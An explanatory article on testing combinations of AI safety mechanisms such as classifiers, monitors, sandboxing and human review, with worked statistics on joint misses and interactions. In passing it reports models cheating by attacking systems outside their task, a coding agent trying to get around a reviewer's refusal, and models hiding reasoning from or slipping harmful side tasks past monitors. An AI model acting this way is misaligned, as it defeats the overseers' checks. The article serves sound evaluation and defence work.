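# Testing combinations of AI safety mechanisms before deployment

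## Safety mechanisms and the ways they affect one another

A safety mechanism is any part of an AI system meant to reduce harm. The system includes the model (the trained network and its weights, which are the numbers set by training), the software around the model, and the people who supervise it. Safety mechanisms are found in all three. A chatbot or coding agent usually has several at once. The model has been trained to refuse certain requests, hidden instructions steer its answers, filters screen inputs and outputs, and a further check may stop an action before it runs.

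Engineers call the layering of safety mechanisms defence in depth. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes it as "multiple layers of independent safeguards", so that others remain when one fails. Developers often do not know whether the layers of a given system are independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) observe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that researchers normally evaluate each standard safeguard alone. A mechanism that works well alone may work better, worse or hardly at all alongside others, and only testing the combination can show which.

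### Where the mechanisms act

Some mechanisms change the model's weights. Developers can remove harmful material from the training data. They can also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the model is trained to produce more of the kind they rate highly. In adversarial training, developers construct attacks and train the model to resist them. In "unlearning", they try to suppress a capability that the model already has. Testers can't simply switch these mechanisms off, so they need two versions of the model to compare the system with and without one.

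Mechanisms that act on the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers, are much easier to change. The most common is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before the user's message. Other mechanisms alter the user's text. One safeguard that Alotaibi and Ahmed examine makes several copies of a request, randomly changes some characters in each, runs the model on every copy and takes a vote.

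Filters act on a model's inputs and outputs. A filter is typically a classifier, often a separate, smaller model, that scores text for harmfulness and blocks it above some threshold. Related monitors examine what happens between the request and the answer, such as the model's internal activity or its chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they reply).

A different set of checks applies to agents, which are AI systems that use tools to run code, send messages or change files. An agent's actions may cause harm regardless of what it writes to the user. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) describes a common arrangement for checking each proposed action before it runs. Fixed rules look for known patterns in the text of the action, and then one or more language models judge the same text. Each can return a verdict of allow, warn, block or review,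 which passes the action to a person. Sandboxing instead limits what any action can reach, for instance by denying the agent access to the internet.

The remaining kind of safety mechanism is human review, or a "human in the loop", in which someone reviews and approves an action before the system carries it out. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) mentions developers who require users to confirm an agent's plan before it proceeds. Human review is slow, and reviewers tend to trust automated systems too much (automation bias). If they approve everything as a result, they add little to the checks that ran before.

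OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards around a model with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, put classifiers around it, and added monitors that check its reasoning and actions and can stop a task. The company concedes that these safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI's later page *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring as the company's means of managing risk from training to deployment. No single one of these mechanisms can replace the rest. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) points out that checking an agent's actions cannot fully neutralise corrupted information the agent took in earlier, and that screening this information well does not remove the need to check the actions.

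### Three forms of interaction

Two mechanisms interact when their combined effect differs from what a tester would predict from the effect of each alone. The prediction needs a stated scale, because measuring effects as differences in percentage points or as ratios can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) uses "interaction" in a related sense, for the relationship between a defence and a risk. The interaction is intended when the defence targets that risk, and unintended when the defence raises or lowers a different one. *AMULET* also treats conflicts among defences as unintended interactions.

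The simplest interaction is a later change that undoes an earlier one. Suppose a developer uses unlearning to suppress a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, and some months later fine-tunes the model (trains it further) to give better answers about laboratory equipment. Bengio and colleagues note that fine-tuning can reverse unlearning, so the second step may unintentionally restore the suppressed knowledge. The later step can itself be a safety measure. *Defenses at Odds* (2026) uses the term "defense conflict" for a case in which a new defence improves on its own target but weakens protection that an earlier defence had established. A test between the two steps would not reveal the damage, because it happens in the second step.

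Two checks can also miss the same cases. In the Swiss cheese model of safety engineering, each layer of protection has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. For example, if two companies train their filters almost entirely on English examples, a harmful request in a language missing from both training sets may well pass both filters. The filters share this weakness because their training data is similar, even though neither affects the other, so a tester could inspect their code for a long time without finding a connection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the limiting case: if all protections fail under exactly the same conditions, combining them adds no protection beyond what one provides. This is why *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends layers that draw on partly independent observations and models, so that one corrupted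 component does not defeat them all.

In the remaining form, one mechanism changes the input of the next. Alotaibi and Ahmed stress that deployed safeguards run in sequence, and that a safeguard which changes the prompt changes what the later ones receive. For example, a developer might add a step that rewrites every request into plain, polite prose to remove manipulative phrasing. If the next safeguard is a filter that learned to recognise harmful requests partly by their aggressive wording, it would then let through some requests that it used to block, because the rewriting removes that wording but keeps the request.

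Training can also make a monitor less effective. Bengio and colleagues describe this problem for monitors that read a model's chain of thought. If developers give the model feedback on its written reasoning, it may learn to omit suspicious steps and still produce the undesired result. The monitor itself stays the same but has less informative text to check.

Interactions can also help. In August 2026, OpenAI described a monitoring system in which detectors that need little compute inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word). They escalate possible problems to slower, more powerful automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of activity. Without the detectors, a developer would have to run the slower check on everything or choose cases blindly. *Towards Safe World Models* gives a similar example from systems that plan ahead, where one safeguard's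 uncertainty signal changes the plan that another part of the system makes. The same connection can do harm, because a strong check that runs only on cases escalated by a weaker one cannot catch any case that the weaker check misses.

### Misses, joint misses and false refusals

Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to a system with two filters, A and B. Both filters read every request in its original form, and the system refuses a request if either filter blocks it. The numbers below are invented.

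| Verdict | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both filters block | 84 | 1 |
| Only A blocks | 6 | 4 |
| Only B blocks | 6 | 3 |
| Neither blocks | 4 | 92 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

A miss is a harmful case that a check lets through. Filter A misses 10 harmful requests, 6 of which filter B blocks. Filter B also misses 10. A joint miss is a harmful case that every check in the stack lets through, and these two filters have 4 joint misses.

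A false refusal occurs when a harmless request gets no answer. Filter A alone would cause 5 false refusals, and filter B alone would cause 4. Together they cause 8 rather than 9, because there is one harmless request that both filters block.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful attempts that obtain a harmful result. It can be lower than the joint miss rate because the model behind the filters may refuse some of the requests that reach it, or answer them uselessly. If 4 of 100 harmful requests reach the model and it gives a harmful answer to 3 of them, the attack success rate is 3%. The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. An attacker who may try ten times will usually succeed more often than one who may try once, so a report of the rate has to state the number of tries allowed.

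The separate miss rates of two filters are not enough to work out how many harmful requests both will miss. If each filter misses 10 of the same 100 harmful requests, both could miss anywhere from 0 to 10 of them.

| Joint misses | Only A blocks | Only B blocks | Both block |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 84 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

In the top row, the two filters miss entirely different requests, so together they stop all of them. In the bottom row, they miss the same ten, so the second filter adds no protection. Multiplying the two miss rates predicts that 1 in 100 requests will get past both filters, but this assumes that their misses are independent, and the separate rates can't show which row is correct.

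As Yang notes, the joint miss rate, the share of requests that every filter misses, can never exceed the smallest of the single miss rates, because the best filter also misses all of those requests. If two filters each miss 10 of 100 requests, the joint miss rate can be zero, since they may miss different ones. If they miss 60 and 70, they must share at least 30 misses. In general, if *a* and *b* are the two miss rates, the joint miss rate lies between max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) and min(*a*, *b*). The totals for each filter are not enough to narrow this range, but a tester who sends both filters the same requests and records each verdict can count the requests that both miss.

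Yang separates false refusals from misses because they combine in opposite ways. The stack fails on a harmful request only if every check misses it, whereas any one check can refuse a harmless request. The separate filters produced 5 and 4 false refusals, so the combined number must be between 5 and 9. Adding a check cannot increase the joint misses or reduce the false refusals, as long as every check receives the same unaltered request and any of them can block it. This is no longer guaranteed if a mechanism rewrites the request, as in the example of the polite prose.

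The result also depends on the rule that combines the filters' verdicts. With the same filters and requests as in the first table, a system that refused only when both filters blocked would let through 16 harmful requests and make one false refusal. A developer who reports the performance of two filters without stating the rule gives an incomplete description.

Actions that a check sends to a person for review are also hard to score, because they have neither run nor been stopped for good. Yang scores them both as caught, because they did not run, and as missed, because nothing stopped them. The right choice depends on whether a reviewer is available to handle them. A tester who assumes there is a reviewer when the deployed system has none will credit the check with catching actions that nobody will stop.

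### Configurations and inputs

All the counts in the first table are for one configuration, meaning a complete choice of mechanisms, settings, order and versions. Changing a filter's threshold creates a new configuration with its own counts, even if the model stays the same. For example, Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model. They have the same weights, but Fable 5, the version for general release, has additional safeguards against misuse.

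A single product may also run several configurations at the same time. OpenAI applies a more cautious boundary to accounts it considers higher risk. When its monitor pauses a task, users of some of its applications may be able to review the action and continue, but the task stops for customers who connect their own software. Testing one of these configurations therefore does not cover the others, even with the same model.

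Each added mechanism multiplies the number of possible configurations. Ten mechanisms that are either on or off give 1,024 configurations, and ten with three settings each give 59,049. Testing each of those 59,049 for one hour would take almost seven years of continuous running. The order of training steps adds more configurations, since a developer can apply six steps in 720 different sequences. Still, the list is finite once someone has named the choices, and the developer controls every item on it, so a developer who cannot test all the options can offer fewer.

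Developers also cannot test every possible input. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of twenty words, most of them nonsense, and real inputs include long conversations, uploaded documents and whatever an agent finds on a web page. Users and attackers choose what to send, and may send inputs that nobody anticipated. An attacker can also choose each input based on the system's response to the last one. The developer can refuse certain kinds of input, but cannot determine in advance which inputs will arrive.

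Every test run pairs one configuration with one input, and testing many of one does not make up for testing few of the other. Sending ten thousand requests to a single configuration may give a good estimate of its miss rate on similar requests, but does not show what happens when someone replaces a filter. Sending one request to all 59,049 configurations shows which settings matter for that request and hardly anything about other requests. Even the same pair may need repeated runs, because language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same system can refuse a request on one run and answer it on another.

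## Stating the configuration and the claim to be tested

Before testing begins, the testers need to write a test specification that states which configuration they will run and which results would count as a failure. Without one, people can disagree about a result even when nobody has made a mistake. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub how often two of its models acknowledge other points of view in answers about politics. Through the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own products, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so less often than the older Sonnet 5 (41.4% against 45.7%). On claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat site, it did so more often (60.2% against 52.9%). The site has a system prompt that asks for even-handedness, while the API test had no added instructions. The claim that the new model acknowledges other views more often therefore holds on claude.ai but not in the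 API test.

### What goes into a specification

A factor is anything about the system that the testers could set differently, and its settings are the values it can take. Factors include the safety mechanisms and their thresholds, as well as a user's level of access, which can matter just as much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released that September, gives completion rates for a kind of security work that has both defensive and offensive uses. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks without Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted defenders, and 92% with it.

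The exact wording of the instructions also matters. In an isolated test, OpenAI told Astra to misbehave and had a monitor read its chain of thought. The monitor caught every case in which the misbehaviour succeeded. When OpenAI added a sentence telling Astra about the monitor, the monitor caught substantially fewer, and the model wrote out much less of its reasoning. A specification that listed only "monitor: on" would be identical for both tests.

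The specification also records the versions of the model, prompts, classifiers, tools, test set and grader. In September 2026 OpenAI corrected Astra's published scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. The same month it updated a test of whether a coding agent accepts a refusal from an automatic reviewer. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs on the first version of the test and 7.3% on the second. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models, so the difference could be due to a change in the test, a change in the model, or chance.

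Testers should list the combinations they exclude, with the reason for each. For example, OpenAI trains its activation classifiers, which read a model's internal activity, separately for each model because the patterns differ between models. Testing one model with another's classifier would waste time. OpenAI also runs a monitor for misaligned behaviour (harmful actions that the user did not ask for), but doesn't apply it to Astra in the Chat Completions interface, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. If OpenAI changed that interface, an excluded combination would become possible, and testers would know from the written reason to look at it again.

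Order of operation includes timing, since a check can hold back an answer until it finishes or run while the system carries on. OpenAI describes both in the same product. When an activation classifier finds a suspicious pattern, the system stops showing text to the user until a second check finishes. The misalignment monitor runs while the agent works, and OpenAI concedes that a harmful action may happen before the monitor intervenes. Testers need to record when the monitor raised an alarm as well as whether it did, because otherwise they would credit it with preventing harm that had already happened.

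The last entry is what happens when a component fails. A check "fails open" if the request continues without it and "fails closed" if the request stops. Missing input counts as a failure even when the check itself is running properly. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, found that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing on long simulated tasks. A monitor that relies on those summaries would often have nothing to read, so someone has to decide beforehand whether the agent should stop when that happens.

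### An example with ten mechanisms

As a hypothetical example, a software company sells other businesses an office assistant that reads email and files, keeps notes between sessions, runs code and can send messages. The assistant has ten safety mechanisms, each of which can be on or off.

| Mechanism | On | Off | If it fails or times out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account screening | Turns away accounts rated high risk | Serves every account | No new sessions |
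| Memory filter | Removes suspicious notes from earlier sessions | Passes on all notes | Passes on no notes |
| Input classifier | Blocks requests scoring above 0.8 | Passes every request | Refuses the request |
| System prompt | Gives rules on private data and approvals | Gives a one-line job description | Refuses the request |
| Safety training | Uses the fully trained model | Uses the version from before safety training | Cannot time out |
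| Activation probe | Stops an answer when internal activity scores above 0.9 | Never stops an answer | Lets the answer continue |
| Output classifier | Withholds text scoring above 0.8 | Shows all text | Withholds the text |
| Tool permissions | Allow only the user's own files and approved contacts | Allow everything the business account can reach | Refuse the action |
| Action judge | A second model allows, blocks or escalates each action | Judges nothing | Sends the action to human review |
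| Human review | A person approves deletions, outside messages and escalated actions | These actions run without approval | Blocks the action after an hour |

A request passes through the mechanisms in the order the table lists them, except that the system prompt and the safety training act throughout the model's work. When the system prompt is "off", the assistant keeps a one-line prompt, because without instructions the model would have no defined job and its failures might have nothing to do with safety. The company also has to train two activation probes, one for the model with safety training and one for the model without it, so that the probe can be on in either case. "Probe on" therefore refers to two slightly different probes, and the specification should mention this.

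Two rows of the table cause a problem together. If the action judge times out, the action goes to human review. But if human review is off, the action runs, and a time-out that looked harmless becomes a miss. The company can fix this before testing by adding a rule that blocks the action when there is no reviewer. With that rule, all 1,024 combinations are allowed.

### Four claims about the same system

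"The safeguards work" could mean at least four things, and each needs a different test. Suppose the company has collected 5,000 harmful tasks and 5,000 harmless ones, and gives the assistant one try at each. The company could write the claims as follows, setting the thresholds before it sees any results.

| Claim | Configurations to run | Passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Each mechanism works alone | All ten off, then each one on by itself | The mechanism at least halves the attack success rate on the tasks it is meant to stop |
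| Adding one does no harm | All ten on, then each one off by itself | Adding the mechanism to the other nine raises the attack success rate by at most 0.2 percentage points and false refusals by at most 0.5 |
| The whole meets a limit | All ten on | The attack success rate is at most 1% and false refusals are at most 3% |
| The whole still meets it if one part fails | Each one failing in turn, with the other nine on | The attack success rate is still at most 1% |

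The first claim needs a separate set of tasks for each mechanism. A memory filter can't do much about a harmful request that the user types in directly, so it would be unfair to fail it for that. The specification also has to state which number must pass the threshold. In one test without its production safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of adversarial requests about cybersecurity, and OpenAI gives a 95% confidence interval of 88.4% to 94.4%. With a threshold of 90%, the estimate passes but the lower end of the interval does not. A developer who chose between them after the test could decide whether the model passes.

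For the second claim, the company has to allow a small increase, since no finite test can show that a mechanism makes exactly no difference. It also has to decide whether the allowance applies to the total or to each kind of harm. OpenAI tested several models in simulated workplaces with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when an agent must ask for the user's approval. These are some of the rates of harmful outcomes for two of the models.

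| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without → with | Astra, without → with |
|---|---:|---:|
| All kinds together | 18.8% → 8.0% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% → 7.4% | 6.8% → 4.3% |
| Data taken out without permission | 14.1% → 8.8% | 4.3% → 4.5% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% → 1.0% | 0.0% → 0.3% |

The policy passes easily for Sol and narrowly for Astra if the rule concerns the total, but it fails for both if the rule forbids an increase in any row. The increases are small, and OpenAI publishes no margins of error with them, so they may well be due to chance. If the rule allowed increases of up to half a percentage point, the policy would pass for both. The comparison also omits the policy's effect on harmless work, which takes longer when an agent keeps asking for approval. OpenAI does not describe which classifiers or monitors were running, so adding the policy to the full product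 might have a different effect.

The third claim is about how a single configuration performs as a whole, not how each part contributes. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran this kind of test on Astra with its safeguards in place. According to OpenAI, the system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 66.2% and 99%, so Astra, the newer system, refused more harmful requests but also more benign ones. OpenAI published no pass mark with these results. Astra would have passed if the minimum refusal rate for harmful requests were 80%, and failed if it were 90%. It would also have failed the 3% limit on false refusals in the table above, although SecureBio used a different set of requests.

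The fourth claim requires a definition of failure. A classifier can fail silently by rating everything as harmless, which has the same effect as switching it off. It can also fail by giving no verdict, and the input classifier in the example then refuses every request. No harmful request is answered, but the assistant is useless, so the table sets no limit on false refusals for this claim. A company whose customers depend on the assistant might still want to limit false refusals or the length of an outage.

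Safety training can fail too, and developers can already test for this with a "helpful-only" model, a version that does not refuse harmful tasks. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 to measure whether the model could run a harmful influence campaign by itself. That version fell well short of the ability needed, while the fully trained model refused the tasks. The first result is more reassuring because it would still hold if someone found a way past the refusals, though only as long as the model's abilities stay the same.

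The last three claims can share their test runs. If silent failure is the only kind that matters, they need eleven configurations, one with everything on and ten with a single mechanism off. Suppose the attack success rate is 0.8% with everything on, 0.4% with the memory filter off and 1.6% with the output classifier off. The assistant meets its 1% limit but would exceed it if the output classifier failed. It would be safer without the memory filter, which adds 0.4 percentage points when the company allowed 0.2. The first claim might still hold for the filter, because it could be useful alone and interfere with another mechanism only when both are on. Testing the first claim takes eleven more configurations, for a total of 22 out of the 1,024.

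### What developers test

Developers publish many test results for parts of a system and some for whole systems. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful conversations on Astra without system-level safeguards, to check that the model's underlying behaviour was good enough. This is sensible, because a strong filter could hide a deterioration in the model. OpenAI also tested resistance to adversarial prompts on the model alone, and notes that these tests measure one layer of the system. Its tests of whether Astra misleads users left out the developer prompt that OpenAI includes in its own products to prevent this.

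Other tests covered the model together with its safeguards. OpenAI re-ran attempts that had worked against earlier systems, a practice called regression testing, and searched automatically for new ones. It found no material regressions, but it found some new weaknesses and added mitigations for them. It also hired four private organisations to test the safeguards and told them at which stage the system had blocked each attempt. Records of this kind could show which cases only one layer catches, but the published account does not give the number of such cases.

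OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary of the same launch, describes monitoring as an additional layer of protection but does not compare the combined safeguards with each one alone. The system card's chapter on safeguards does not describe a test in which one layer fails while the others keep running. OpenAI may have done such tests internally, since it writes a longer, private safeguards report. An outside reader can find evidence for the first and third claims, a little for the second, and hardly any for the fourth.

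Unless it notes otherwise, Anthropic similarly tests Claude Haiku 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards in its products. For some other tests, it gives separate results for the API and claude.ai. For example, on requests that could encourage disordered eating, Claude Opus 5.5 gave harmless responses slightly less often than Opus 5 through the API (95.64% compared with 96.89%), but the difference on claude.ai was within the margin of error.

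One of Anthropic's evaluations does vary a safeguard, the monitor's access to the model's reasoning. Anthropic checked whether its models could carry out a harmful side task during an assigned job without an automated monitor catching them. Haiku 5.5 almost never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning. With the reasoning hidden, it succeeded 6% of the time on one test, and Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time. Anthropic explains that Haiku often declined to try and that the monitor caught most of its attempts. The 6% therefore reflects both the model's training and the monitor, and a developer who wanted to replace either would need to know their separate effects.

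### Tested and deployed configurations

Some protections exist only in the model developer's own product. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 had become worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with the problem by updating the claude.ai system prompt and planned to address it in training for later models. Other developers who use the model through the API write their own prompts, so they can't assume they have the same protection.

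Other tests leave out safeguards that the product has. OpenAI gave its models some of the hardest tasks from a security benchmark and checked whether they would cheat by attacking a system outside the task. It ran this test without its production cybersecurity safeguards. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated this way in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did.

These results suggest that Sol's training alone does not reliably keep it within its assigned task, which matters for the fourth claim because the other safeguards can fail. As OpenAI notes, the results do not give the rate for the released product. The safeguards missing from these runs might have stopped nearly all of them, or few of them if the safeguards mainly recognise harmful requests from users. Finding out would require a test with those safeguards on. OpenAI also cautions that Astra's clean result comes from two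 planted systems and is limited evidence about other tasks.

Someone would have to check the assumption that 55.4% is an upper limit for Sol with its safeguards on. The assumption would hold for a single answer, because a classifier can only block things. But an agent can respond to a block by trying something else, as Sol sometimes did after the automatic reviewer refused an action.

Published accounts sometimes omit part of the configuration. OpenAI summarises tests in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult security tasks in a simulation. Astra went beyond its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and the institute could not yet determine how much this influenced the model's actions. OpenAI does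 not state whether its classifiers were on in these runs, so a reader cannot tell how close the tested system was to the product.

Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which tests whether hidden instructions in outside content can mislead an agent, OpenAI reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. Anthropic reports 1.0% for Opus 5.5 without its extra protections. The companies may also have used different versions of the benchmark, so the gap is hard to interpret. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* points out a related problem in OpenAI's launch material, where some of the Claude scores on security tasks come from Mythos, which runs with fewer safety classifiers than the publicly available Fable 5.1. Mythos is probably the better choice for comparing what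 the models can do, because classifiers would block some of the tasks, but it is the wrong choice for comparing what the public can get them to do.

Developers sometimes skip a test because a more capable model has already passed it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, faults Anthropic for preparing no new risk report for Opus 4.8 on the grounds that the model was no more advanced than Mythos Preview. The reasoning is plausible for dangerous abilities, since a weaker model should be able to do less harm with them, but much less so for safeguards. By Anthropic's own figures, hidden instructions succeed against the smaller Haiku 5.5 within 15 attempts 7.1% of the time, about seven times as often as against Opus 5.5, so any filter placed around Haiku would have more successful attacks to catch.

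## Measuring the interaction between two mechanisms

The 22 test configurations for the office assistant cannot show whether any two of its mechanisms interact. The smallest experiment that can measure an interaction is a two-by-two experiment. For the input and output classifiers, this means testing the assistant with neither classifier, with each one alone, and with both, while the other eight mechanisms stay all off or all on. With the other eight off, the company never tests both classifiers together, and with the other eight on, it never turns both classifiers off. Adding the missing configuration in either case would complete the experiment.

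A two-by-two experiment has four arms, or groups of test runs: neither mechanism, A only, B only, and both. Everything else stays the same. Suppose a tester measures the attack success rate (Y) in each arm and gets the invented results below. The first digit after Y shows whether A is on, and the second whether B is on.

| | B off | B on |
|---|---:|---:|
| A off | Y00 = 0.40 | Y01 = 0.10 |
| A on | Y10 = 0.20 | Y11 = 0.05 |

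### One set of results on three scales

Mechanism A lowers attack success by 20 percentage points when B is off, but by only 5 points when B is on. The additive interaction is the difference between these two effects:

Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00 = 0.05 − 0.20 − 0.10 + 0.40 = +0.15

Because Y measures harm, the plus sign means that the pair prevents less harm than the sum of the separate effects. Those effects add up to 50 percentage points, but the attack success rate was only 40% to begin with. The rate cannot fall below zero, so the additive interaction between two mechanisms this strong had to be positive.

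The ratio scale compares proportions. A alone leaves half of the successful attacks, and B alone leaves a quarter. Together they leave an eighth, which is exactly a half times a quarter, so there is no interaction on this scale:

(Y11 × Y00) / (Y10 × Y01) = (0.05 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.10) = 1

The third scale uses the odds of a successful attack, meaning the success rate divided by the failure rate, and takes their natural logarithm.

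| Arm | Success rate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.667 | −0.405 |
| A only | 0.20 | 0.250 | −1.386 |
| B only | 0.10 | 0.111 | −2.197 |
| Both | 0.05 | 0.053 | −2.944 |

Applying the additive formula to the last column gives −2.944 + 1.386 + 2.197 − 0.405, or about +0.23. The same four rates therefore show a large interaction, none, or a modest one, depending on the scale. VanderWeele and Knol (2014) point out in *A Tutorial on Interaction* that if two factors both have an effect, they must interact on at least one scale. A report should therefore give all four rates as well as the scale it uses, so that readers can calculate the interaction on the other two scales.

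The additive scale is the right one for decisions about the amount of harm. Over 10,000 attacks like those in the test, adding A prevents 500 successes if the system already has B and 2,000 if it doesn't. The developer can weigh that number against A's cost and its false refusals. In VanderWeele and Knol's medical example, asbestos raised the risk of lung cancer from 0.11% to 0.67% among non-smokers and from 0.95% to 4.5% among smokers. The risk ratio is higher for non-smokers, but removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives.

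The ratio scale shows whether A still removes the same share of attacks once B is in place. If every attack succeeds without the mechanisms, so that Y00 is 1, it gives the independence prediction, which multiplies the two miss rates. The result depends on whether the tester counts successful or blocked attacks. In the example, the formula gives 1 for successful attacks but 0.79 for blocked attacks, whose shares are 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95.

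On the log-odds scale, counting blocked attacks instead of successful ones changes only the sign of the result. Predicted rates also stay between 0% and 100%, which makes the scale convenient for statistical models that cover several AI models or kinds of attack. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to pay for a filter, since few people can picture 0.23 log-odds. When attacks rarely succeed, the log-odds and ratio scales give similar results.

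None of these numbers is enough to tell whether a combination is worse than one of its parts. In the example, the combination is better than either part, despite the positive additive interaction. If the rate with both mechanisms were 0.14 instead of 0.05, adding A to a system with B would let more attacks through. VanderWeele and Knol call this a "qualitative" or "crossover" interaction, because the same treatment helps in one setting and harms in another. This is the result a developer most needs to know about, and it does not depend on the scale, since 0.14 is more than 0.10 on every scale.

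### The arm with no mechanism

Measuring the interaction requires an arm with neither mechanism, even though nobody plans to release that system. Results from the other three arms are compatible with very different interactions. If their rates are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, for example, the size and direction of the interaction depend on the rate in the missing arm.

| Attack success with neither | Additive interaction | Ratio |
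|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.625 |
| 0.40 | +0.15 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | +0.55 | 2.00 |

In the top row, the effects are additive. In the bottom row, the pair lets through twice as many attacks as the ratio scale predicts. Testers can run the unprotected arm in an isolated environment, where a successful attack does no damage.

"Neither" refers only to the two mechanisms under study. The company could keep the assistant's other eight mechanisms all on or all off, and the interaction might differ between those two settings. The company would need a larger experiment to find out how a third mechanism changes the interaction.

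### Why interactions need more data

Suppose a tester divides N runs equally among the four arms, with different inputs in each. Let σ be the standard deviation of single results, a measure of how much they vary, and assume it is the same in every arm. The average effect of A compares the N/2 runs that have A with the N/2 that do not. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is

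√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction combines four separate averages, each from only N/4 runs, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of the interaction between two mechanisms is twice that of one mechanism's average effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so measuring the interaction as precisely as the average effect takes four times as many runs. If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, the standard error has to halve again to give an equally clear result, which takes sixteen times as many runs in total.

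The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) gives this derivation and stresses that "half as large" is an assumption. The assumption holds if a treatment has an effect of 15 in one group and 25 in the other, since the difference of 10 is half the average of 20. If the effects are 10 and 30, estimating the interaction takes four times as much data as estimating the average effect. If they are 0 and 40, it takes the same amount. Detecting that one safety mechanism slightly weakens another therefore takes far more data than detecting that it completely disables it.

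Ignoring this can lead researchers to overestimate interactions as well as miss them. According to the same post, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting an average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. When it detects one, it overestimates the size more than threefold on average, because only unusually large estimates stand out from the noise.

With 100 runs in each arm, the example gives an additive interaction of 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 29.4. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either side of the estimate would take about 830 runs per arm. The average effect of A is estimated more precisely, at 12.5 points with an interval from 5.3 to 19.7, but a developer choosing whether to add A needs to know its effect without B, which is 20 points, or with B, which is 5. Walter and Belo (2023) warn in *Design and analysis of factorial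 clinical trials* that such averages can mislead when treatments interact. They cite a review of 44 factorial medical trials, 82% of which used the design mainly to test two treatments on one group of patients. Trials planned that way are often too small to detect an interaction.

Testing for an interaction requires estimating the difference between A's effect without B and its effect with B. Finding that only one of the two effects is statistically significant is not enough, and Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this inference among the reasons so many small studies appear to find interactions. With 60 runs per arm in the example, A's effect is significant without B (20 points, with an interval from 4 to 36) but not with B (5 points, from −4 to 14). The difference between the two effects is 15 points, with an interval from −4 to 34, so the experiment has not established an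 interaction.

### Pairing, repetition and random order

Testers need far fewer runs if they send the same inputs through all four arms. Suppose they try 100 attacks, the mechanisms can only block content, and the model always answers the same input the same way. Sixty attacks fail even without protection. Of the other 40, 5 would be stopped only by A, 15 only by B, and 15 by either one, while 5 would get past both. These counts give the four rates in the example.

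The tester can now calculate the additive interaction for each attack separately. It is 1 for the 15 attacks that each mechanism would stop on its own, and 0 for the other 85. The +0.15 is therefore the share of attacks that the sum of the two effects counts twice. The standard error falls from 7.3 points to 3.6, a reduction that would otherwise take about four times as many runs. This reduction is smaller if the model's answers vary from run to run.

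Pairing works only if the records show which results belong to the same input. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when language models should hand reasoning to tools, kept its results for 5,000 test items but did not link them across conditions, so it had to base an important comparison on three averages per condition. Linking the items would have required no further model calls.

Trying a hundred attacks ten times each gives less information about attacks in general than trying a thousand different attacks once, so the calculation has to group repeats of the same attack. *SameFact* (2026) grouped linked pairs of test cases in the same way. It varied how a task was framed and which actions were available, and measured how strongly safety facts changed a model's first action. The interaction was +28.0 points for Mistral and +12.1 for Qwen, while the published figures for DeepSeek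 give −24.1. An interaction measured on one model may have the opposite sign on another.

A mechanism that requires training adds chance variation that extra prompts cannot reduce. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so the same recipe produces a slightly different model each time. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared pairs of models that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes those choices. For one of two designs, the difference in the models' prediction error was statistically significant.

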